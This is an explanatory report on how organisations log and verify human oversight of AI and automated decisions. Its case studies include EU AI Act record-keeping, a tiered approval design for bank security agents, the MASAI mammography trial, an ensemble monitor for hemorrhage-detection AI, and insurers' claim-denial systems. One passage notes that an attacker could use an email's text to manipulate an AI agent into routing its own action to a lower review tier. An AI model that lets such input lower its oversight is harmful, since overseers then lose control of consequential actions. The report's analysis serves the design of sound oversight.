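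Two of the fields address a complaint about how organisations prove oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a forum the Commission hosts, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may know that the override happened but not what the clinician saw. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention and where cases are escalated.

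The Act doesn't specify most of these fields for an admissions system. A college could probably comply with a record that has fewer fields, but it would then have more trouble showing that its officers do more than click "approve".

### Append-only storage and shared formats

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. In append-only storage, users can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. If officer A-17 later finds that the certificate was forged, the system adds a correction that refers to the original entry, and both stay visible.

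An administrator with full access may still be able to tamper with the files. A common defence is to give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. The administrator could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, so the organisation should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control. This can reveal changes to entries already written, but it can't detect events the system never logged or false reasons a reviewer typed.

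Practitioners told NIST that logging tends to fragment when several companies' software handles one decision, and shared formats help with this. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains common rules for recording what software does. It represents a request as a trace of timed steps called spans. In the college's case, one span could cover the retrieval of the application and another the call to a language model. The project's conventions for generative AI standardize the names of details such as the model and the number of tokens (fragments of text) it processed. An engineer can then combine the college's records with the supplier's without working out that "model_id" in one means "engine" in the other. The conventions mainly serve debugging and performance monitoring, so the college would probably need its own fields for the review tier, the reviewer and the reason for a decision.

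### A design with three approval tiers

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, combine many of these elements in a design for AI agents that help banks' security teams. Its append-only log would record every prompt, document search, tool call, human decision and denied request. The agents' actions fall into three review tiers:

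| Tier | Typical actions | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible work such as summaries and lookups | None |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, actions that depend on the agent's confidence, reversible containment of a threat, draft notices to regulators | An analyst countersigns |
| 3 | Severe, hard-to-reverse, customer-impacting or legally binding actions | A named person approves and records a justification |

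In the worked example, an email that seems to impersonate a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the case as medium severity with a confidence of 0.71, and proposes holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. These ratings send the case to Tier 2, where it waits for an analyst to countersign. But the boundaries between tiers are hard to draw. If the email is genuine, holding the payment affects a customer, which would seem to put the case in Tier 3.

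The main AI agent chooses the tier based on the type of action, its severity, its reversibility and the agent's confidence. AWS instead advises leaving that choice to fixed rules, so that an attacker can't manipulate a model into choosing a lower tier. Fatouros and colleagues include defences against manipulated inputs, but the agent would still read text written by the email's author before rating the email.

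The design was untested when it was published. The planned evaluation runs six tasks on a single workstation with synthetic data. The routing passes if it scores at least 0.9 on macro-F1, which averages the tiers' accuracy scores with equal weight. That is a lenient bar if Tier 3 cases are rare in the test. The system could send two in five of them to a lower tier, handle everything else almost perfectly, and still score about 0.91. None of the planned criteria measures how often the analysts catch errors. The design would record where each case went and who signed it, but passing the tests wouldn't establish that the analysts' review was effective.

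### Full logs and data protection

The record that best explains a decision is often the one that reveals most about a person. A nursing application may contain grades, references and a note about an illness. EU data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act doesn't suspend those rules. (Consumer chatbots raise the conflict more sharply, since their users may write about anything.)

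One remedy is to redact the log by replacing the applicant's name with a code and leaving out her illness. Where possible, Fatouros and colleagues similarly store references to sensitive evidence instead of copying it. But redaction can remove information needed to explain an error. If the college deleted each certificate's country of issue from the log, it might never notice that the model misreads certificates from one country.

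Limiting access to logs preserves more information. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide to the Act, advises organisations to define who can read logs and under what conditions. The supplier's engineers might see model versions and error codes, while only admissions staff could open an application. The system should also log who looks at the records, since an employee can misuse a log without altering it.

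Shorter retention is harder to arrange, because the six-month minimum applies to the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, on the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, describes this minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. If the software copies every application into its log, the college can't simply delete the copies after a month. Designing the log from the start to hold only a reference to each application is safer, because the application itself can then follow the college's ordinary deletion schedule.

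This also eases the conflict between append-only storage and deletion. The college can erase the application and keep the log entry, as long as the entry doesn't contain details that must also be deleted. An auditor can then see that officer A-17 overruled the model, but can't check whether the officer was right. For some police searches, the law requires police to stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it if the authority refuses authorisation.

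Under the omnibus, organisations that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to look for bias in an AI system must apply measures such as pseudonymisation, restrict and document access, avoid sharing the data, and delete it when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions apply only to bias checks, but a college that must keep similar data in its logs could sensibly adopt most of them.

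### Does the required oversight work?

There is little evidence that human oversight works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, overstates this by objecting that the Act relies on oversight "when there is no evidence that it actually works". Chaturvedi and colleagues screened 4,512 records and reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. They found that researchers often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what power to overrule. Researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them. The review doesn't cover every kind of high-risk system, but many organisations are now adopting language models.

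*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points out that inspectors can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against fixed standards, but that the requirement for effective human oversight fits traditional compliance tests less easily. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but it is harder to test whether a tired officer will press it at the right moment, because the officer's behaviour may differ between Monday morning and Friday afternoon.

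In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, an approval step that never prevents or reduces harm isn't effective, however well the organisation documents it. They also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

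The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. At the nursing college, the officer provides real-time oversight by correcting a refusal before it goes out. A developer could provide systemic oversight by noticing that officers keep overruling the model on foreign certificates, and retraining it. A college official could provide compliance oversight by seeing the same pattern in complaints and ordering the retraining. The systemic and compliance layers depend heavily on the log, because no single application reveals the pattern.

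Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means finding wrong outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means people correct errors and leave sound outputs alone, ideally so well that the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Only synergy accounts for the harm reviewers do when they overturn a correct output. That harm can outweigh the benefit of the errors they catch, as calculated earlier.

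This is a better target than the presence of a reviewer, but it is hard to measure because it requires estimating how much harm would have occurred without the oversight. The college could get part of that estimate from seeded tests of its officers. It could also ask officers to judge a sample of applications without seeing the model's recommendation, and compare the results. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require either test and sets no minimum catch rate. Unless the coming standards or national authorities require such figures, a deployer may be able to comply with the law without collecting them.

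## How AI scores decide how many radiologists read a scan

In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and the Swedish programme finds only about five cancers per 1,000 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which the second reader found only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Their trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether an AI system could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

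The Canadian and EU rules set the level of oversight for a whole system, whereas MASAI set it for each scan. The researchers also followed the women for two years, long enough to count many of the errors not caught at screening.

### How the trial allocated readers

The trial ran within the national screening programme at four sites in southwest Sweden, from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 opted out. After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI, as usual.

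In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first scored each scan from 1 to 10 on how likely it was to show cancer. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image. It flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

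Radiologists saw the score from the start, but they read the image once before turning on the AI's marks. They could then clear the woman, recall her, or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. Radiologists therefore made every decision to clear or recall a woman. When the AI failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it, so a software failure increased the amount of review.

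The interim analysis, which covered about 40,000 women in the AI group, shows how strongly the cancers were concentrated at the top of the scale:

| Score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 490 extra-high-risk scans alone accounted for 136 of the 244 cancers.

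A rough calculation shows how much more a second reading helps when the AI score is high. If the second reader's extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women were spread across the scores in the same proportions as the cancers in the table, a second reading would find an extra cancer in about one in 190 scans with a score of 10, and in about one in 70,000 with a score of 1 to 7. The real gap is probably smaller, because the cancers that one radiologist overlooks tend to be subtle, and the AI may also give those low scores. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, compared with only 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

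### Where the 44% saving comes from

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. The other numbers in the trial papers make it possible to reconstruct these totals almost exactly, counting two readings for each consensus meeting:

| Type of reading | AI group | Control group |
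|---|---|---|
| First reading of each scan | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Second reading | 4,168 | 52,872 |
| Consensus meetings | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Total | 61,257 | 109,660 |

The AI group had 4,168 second readings, 3,800 of scans with a score of 10 and 368 of scans with no score. The totals differ slightly from the published ones, probably because of repeat images and a few women who received the other group's procedure.

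Nearly all of the saving comes from dropping second readings. Dropping the second reader for every woman would have saved only about 48%, because each scan would still need one reading and the consensus meetings would continue. Keeping a second reader for the riskiest scans therefore reduced the saving by less than four percentage points.

Lång and colleagues did not measure how much time the reduction in readings saved. They estimated that at 50 scans an hour, the reduction up to the interim analysis would have spared one radiologist 4.6 months of work. Scans with many AI marks may take longer than average to read, which would make the true saving smaller.

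### Cancers found and cancers missed

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors then diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts.

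| Result | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found (338 of 420 in the AI group), so it measures detection by the AI and the radiologists together. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared. The false positive rate was therefore about 1.5% in both groups.

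Counting every interval cancer as a miss overstates the radiologists' errors, since some tumours only become visible after the scan. In previous studies, researchers re-examined the earlier mammograms and found highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because finding extra cancers raises it whether or not they would ever have caused harm. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, while interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared later, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, and diagnosing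 these is called overdiagnosis, because treating them does her no good.

Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the 76 extra cancers mattered, because 53 were invasive and there was no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. They acknowledge that nine extra in-situ cancers of intermediate grade could add to overdiagnosis. The largest increase among invasive cancers was also in the lowest grade, with 100 cases in the AI group against 67 in the other. The next screening round should help show whether the AI is finding cancers earlier, since the AI group should then have fewer left to find.

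### What the non-inferiority test establishes

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, which suits a method whose main attraction is that it saves work. The researchers set the margin in advance at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group, or about 0.35 extra per 1,000 women at the control group's rate. Statistics couldn't determine the right margin, because choosing it meant judging how many more missed cancers would be acceptable in return for less reading.

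The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of 18%, which would mean roughly 17 more interval cancers among 53,000 women.

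Some coverage went further than this. ecancer, which republished the journal's press release, presented the 12% fall as an effect of the AI, and Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* took it to show that the AI was better at finding cancers that a human might miss. Gommers and colleagues were more careful, stating that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, likewise describes the fall as nonsignificant, but still concludes that AI-supported reading has a role in the future of screening.

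The test also applies to the AI group as a whole, so it doesn't show that one reader is as good as two for a scan with a score of 9. Extra cancers found in high-scoring scans could offset some missed in low-scoring ones.

### Separating the AI's help from the allocation

Most scans in the AI group had one radiologist instead of the control group's two, but that radiologist also saw the AI's score and, on the more suspicious scans, its marks. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes. Removing the second reader from 92% of scans is unlikely to have increased detection by itself, so the 29% rise in cancers found at screening is probably due in good part to the scores and marks. Single reading may even have missed some cancers, with the AI's help more than making up for them. A hospital that copied the allocation but hid the scores couldn't expect the same results.

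Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's scores to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they saw low scores and to miss fewer cancers when they saw high ones. They concluded that this automation bias did no harm, because false positives did not increase. Radiologists also recalled only 39% of the women whose scans the AI had flagged as extra high risk, so they weren't simply following the AI.

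This is good evidence that the AI didn't lead radiologists to make unnecessary recalls. It is weaker evidence about the opposite danger, that a radiologist relaxes on seeing a score of 2 and overlooks a tumour. Those errors would appear as interval cancers among the low-scoring scans. Lång and colleagues also warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time if studies show it to be safe.

Other trials offer some indirect evidence that much of MASAI's gain came from helping the reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study did not see the AI's results. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in that study increased detection by about 4%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In a Korean study where single readers had the AI's support, detection was 13.8% higher.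 But the review advises against pooling the trials because they addressed different questions, and those differences also make it risky to compare their gains directly.

To investigate this better, the MASAI team is running the same AI on the control group's scans, Lång said in an interview for Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. In both groups, two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, so a difference between the groups there would suggest that the AI helped. Results for low-scoring scans will be harder to interpret, because in the AI group one fewer radiologist read each scan, and that radiologist also saw the score.

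### Likelihood of cancer and harm from missing it

Transpara's score estimates how likely a scan is to show cancer, not how much harm would follow if the radiologist missed it. In the expected-cost rule, the score serves as a proxy for the chance of an error, while the trial treats the loss from a missed cancer as roughly constant. Canada's visa triage makes a similar simplification, but the simplification is easier to defend in cancer screening, where a miss is nearly always serious.

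Missing an aggressive tumour in a woman of 45 is more dangerous than missing a slow-growing one in a woman of 79, but either scan goes to a single radiologist if it scores 9. The screening programme accounts for some differences between women by varying how often it screens them. It screens women with a moderate hereditary risk or a history of breast cancer every year, and other women every 18 months or two years.

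The AI score is also only an indirect guide to where a second reader would help most, because it estimates the likelihood of cancer, not the likelihood that the first reader will be wrong. A large, obvious tumour gets a score of 10 and therefore two readers, although almost any radiologist would spot it.

### Experts' reservations

*Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) reports the views of three American radiologists. Wendie Berg called MASAI "an excellent use case for AI", but noted that it covered only one round of screening and that the benefits might not last. Stamatia Destounis also wanted long-term data. Amy Patel pointed out that American mammograms usually have a single reader, which makes it unclear how far the results apply in the United States. AI would reduce the reading workload there by much less, because there is hardly any second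 reading to remove.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praised the trial's size and realistic setting. He cautioned that it was limited to one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, that the readers were fairly experienced, and that the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity.

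The researchers accept most of these points. They are studying cost-effectiveness, reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original scan, and planning to follow the women into the next round. They also stored the trial's mammograms to test updated versions of the software against known outcomes. The trial tested version 1.7.0, and a new version could shift the scores and change how many scans get a second reader. Even in the trial, only 7.2% of scans scored 10, although the supplier had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth there. Lång and colleagues say any hospital using such a system would need to monitor its performance.

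Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist still reads every scan. In November 2026 England began a larger trial of AI in breast screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Estimating whether a single output is right

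The MASAI researchers could measure the catch rate because they matched the women's records with a cancer registry and waited two years. A radiologist who has to decide today whether to trust an AI's output can't wait that long. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the output with those of several other models. This method, developed at Stanford University, is called the ensemble monitoring model.

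Fang and colleagues tested their monitor on AI that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. The main system was an FDA-cleared commercial product, whose inner workings the hospital can't see. It reports whether there is a bleed and which images look suspicious. The researchers trained five other neural networks, with different designs, to do the same job. Each network analyzes the scan independently, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial AI. The monitor uses only the scan and the AI's output, so a hospital can run it without the supplier's cooperation.

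The number of networks that agree determines how much the radiologist should trust the AI on that scan:

| Networks that agree with the AI | When the AI reports a bleed | When the AI reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More confidence | More confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 | Less confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 | Less confidence | Less confidence |

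"Similar" means about as much confidence as the radiologist would have without the monitor. When confidence is lower, the radiologist might ignore the AI's output and read the scan as usual.

Fang and colleagues chose these thresholds using radiologists' feedback and the AI's accuracy at each level of agreement. If the AI reports no bleed and four of the five networks disagree, the radiologist gets no warning, even though a missed bleed can be fatal. Like Transpara's score, the thresholds reflect the chance of an error more than the harm it would do.

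### What the monitor caught

The networks learned from 18,370 scans in a public data set. Fang and colleagues then tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The commercial AI was right on 80% of them.

The AI was wrong on 8.5% of the 1,617 scans where all five networks agreed with it, and on 35% of the 1,302 scans where at least one disagreed. Agreement is therefore useful for judging which outputs to trust. It tended to be highest when a bleed was large or the brain was clearly normal, and lower when a bleed was subtle or something else, such as a tumour or a calcium deposit, looked like blood.

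The 138 scans on which the AI and all five networks were wrong together are more worrying, because the monitor tells the radiologist to be more confident in exactly those cases. They make up less than 5% of all scans but 23% of the AI's errors. In 117 of them the AI had missed a bleed. (Fang and colleagues label these cases negative, but their counts match the 1,315 bleeds in the data set only if the label refers to the AI's output.)

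If the networks' mistakes were independent, this would almost never happen. Even if each network had tossed a coin on the scans the AI got wrong, all five would have agreed with it only about 3% of the time. The networks have different designs, but the same scans are hard for all of them. They may also have learned from some of the same data as the commercial AI, whose training set is not public. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous mistakes could give doctors false confidence and suggest training the networks on artificially generated difficult cases.

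### How the benefit depends on how common bleeds are

Nearly half of the test scans showed a bleed, a higher share than in most hospital departments. At Stanford, the figure was about 35% for inpatients, 9% for outpatients and 7% for emergency patients. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled the data to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. For each setting, they compared the relative gain in accuracy from reviewing the low-confidence cases with the rate of false alarms, or warnings about correct outputs.

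| Scans with a bleed | Gain when AI reports a bleed | False alarms | Gain when AI reports no bleed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

As bleeds become rarer, the AI's reports of a bleed become less reliable and its reports of no bleed become more reliable. At its error rates on the test data, a reported bleed would be real about 87% of the time if 30% of scans had one, but only 46% of the time if 5% did. A warning about a reported bleed is therefore more useful where bleeds are rare. But if 5% of scans had a bleed, a report of no bleed would be right about 98% of the time, so few of those reports would need correcting and most warnings about them would be false alarms.

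Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about "no bleed" outputs have a favourable balance only in the 30% setting. That may be too strict, because they weigh an unnecessary second look about as heavily as a missed bleed. By their figures, the 5% setting would produce roughly three or four unnecessary looks for every missed bleed found. If a second look takes a few minutes and a missed bleed can kill, that could easily be worth it. However, frequent false alarms may teach radiologists to ignore the monitor.

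The gains are also a best case, because the calculation assumes that a radiologist who reviews a low-confidence scan always gets it right. No radiologists reviewed the flagged scans to test this, so the study measures how well the monitor finds doubtful outputs, but not how much its warnings would help a tired doctor.

### Using the monitor in a hospital

The monitor can work on new scans without their true answers, but building it requires many scans with known answers. Performance generally improved with more training data, though the gains began to level off at around 10,000 scans. Four or five networks worked better than one or two. To monitor AI that looks for something else, such as a broken bone, a hospital would need a new set of labelled scans, which smaller hospitals may struggle to assemble. Fang and colleagues suggest using language models to extract the labels from radiologists'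 existing reports.

A hospital could also log the level of agreement for every scan and track it over time. If full agreement fell from 55% of scans to 40% in the month after the hospital installed a new scanner, staff would have reason to check the AI before they knew whether any diagnosis had been wrong. A stable level would not guarantee that the AI was still accurate, because the networks could be making the same new mistakes as the AI.

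*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), reports that the monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data. The brief recommends that policymakers consider requiring suppliers to enable performance monitoring as a condition of selling AI to hospitals. Because suppliers are often reluctant to disclose how their models work, it also proposes independent oversight, for example through the American College of Radiology's accreditation of imaging facilities.

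## Health insurance claims denied with little human review

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist looked at every scan, but doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, apparently approved claim denials without looking at them. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, and no court has yet ruled on it.

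### How PxDx worked

The system's name, PxDx, is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses it accepted as reasons for certain tests and treatments. When a patient's doctor sent in a bill, software compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code and paid the claim automatically if they matched. If they didn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said.

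The software followed a fixed matching rule and was not trained on data. Cigna (2023) described it as neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. The first claim is fair, but a rule for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. The label makes little difference to the quality of the review, because a doctor who signs without reading adds nothing, whether the software is a lookup table or a neural network.

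The design was sensible in principle because the software could only approve claims and a person made every refusal, as with Canada's visa applications. Cigna says it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures and that the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked. That is compatible with ProPublica's figures, since 300,000 denials would be 6% of five million claims. But the 94% figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the rest.

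Cigna used PxDx because reviewing claims cost too much. Former executives said that denying a claim the usual way, with a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars, about the price of many of the tests. Cigna had therefore been paying small claims without checking them. PxDx reduced the cost of a review, c in the earlier inequality, to almost nothing by skipping most of the review.

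In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. A company presentation estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have exceeded the saving from a denial. Cigna added the test, although the presentation included a warning that the denials would "create a negative customer experience". The company weighed the stakes once for the whole test, before seeing any of the claims it would deny.

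Most patients risked having to pay a bill. Cigna points out that they had already had the treatment, that their doctors could resubmit the claim with a corrected code, and that doctors in its network shouldn't pass the cost on to them. But a mistake could take months to fix. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer read his medical record and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

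### What the time records showed

Cigna's own monthly scorecards revealed the problem by showing medical directors how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, and two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would have taken Cigna's doctors a total of about 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

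Anyone with access to the scorecards could have done this arithmetic without knowing how the software worked or whether any denial was wrong. ProPublica describes the scorecards as a record of speed, and a manager who only wants to know whether claims are being processed quickly will see 121,000 denials as a good result.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it filed with patients who are suing it, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate but doesn't offer another. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also says physicians review claims individually and receive no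 more than 50 at a time.

The limit of 50 is consistent with both the former doctor's account and Cigna's. Even Cigna's description of the review doesn't mention the patient's medical record, so the two sides disagree partly about what counts as a review. The report led to inquiries in both houses of Congress, according to HealthLeaders.

### The lawsuits over PxDx and nH Predict

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim.

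The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used PxDx. The court rejected this reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also said that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't oversee the algorithm. But it dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits.

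The court did look at evidence on one point, whether PxDx had handled the plaintiffs' claims. It found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter, and Cigna had no such letters for these three. They had no evidence to the contrary, so they lost the right to sue over the system. Patients can't easily tell which process denied their claims, so they depend on the insurer's log to record it.

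In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using the PxDx process to determine whether some services are medically necessary. California law requires a clinician for that kind of decision. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and only two of the original plaintiffs remained after *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another. They want to represent everyone whose claims PxDx denied. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes March 2027 as the deadline for the final brief on whether they can.

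The lawsuit against UnitedHealth involves higher stakes. The company's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage. An elderly patient sent home too early because of a wrong denial may get a refund by winning an appeal months later, but will still have missed the care.

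UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that question for later. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how much was due to the tool and how much to naviHealth's staff and policies.

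The court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the people who recommend or decide on care, and documents from its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to disclose the source code or data. This limit seems reasonable, since the dispute is about whether doctors could and did disagree with the tool, and staff records are more likely than code to show that.

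In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). So far, neither court has found that software wrongly denied anyone's care.

### Which decisions need a clinician

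California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. The patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. In 2024 the state passed SB 1120, which explicitly applies the principle to software, and other states later passed similar laws.

Insurance regulators took a broader approach in December 2023, when the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the states' regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* explains that, under the bulletin, an insurer's controls should match the potential harm to consumers, among other factors. The federal government began its own experiment, a Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in January 2026.

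| Rule | Decisions that need a clinician | Standard for the review itself |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
| Texas, SB 815 (2025) | Adverse determinations, which software may not make even in part | None added |
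| Maryland, HB 820 (2025) | Denying, delaying or changing care | None for the clinician; the insurer must review the software's performance at least quarterly |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (in force since mid-2026) | Denials on grounds of medical necessity | A medical director must review each denial individually, use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| NAIC model bulletin | None specified | Controls in proportion to the possible harm |
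| Medicare's WISeR pilot | Any finding that a service fails Medicare's coverage rules | No minimum time or catch rate in the announced design |

Arizona's rule comes closest to describing a real review. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would be hard to defend there, or in California, where the clinician has to consider the patient's history. But none of these rules sets a minimum review time, a maximum workload or a rate at which reviewers must catch errors. A doctor who glances at the history for a few seconds could claim to have considered it, and a regulator would need other evidence to disprove that.

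SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that a matching rule isn't AI. Its larger gap is that federal law largely keeps state insurance rules from applying to employers that fund their own health plans and to private Medicare plans like those in the nH Predict case. The court in that case held that a federal statute overrode several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims.

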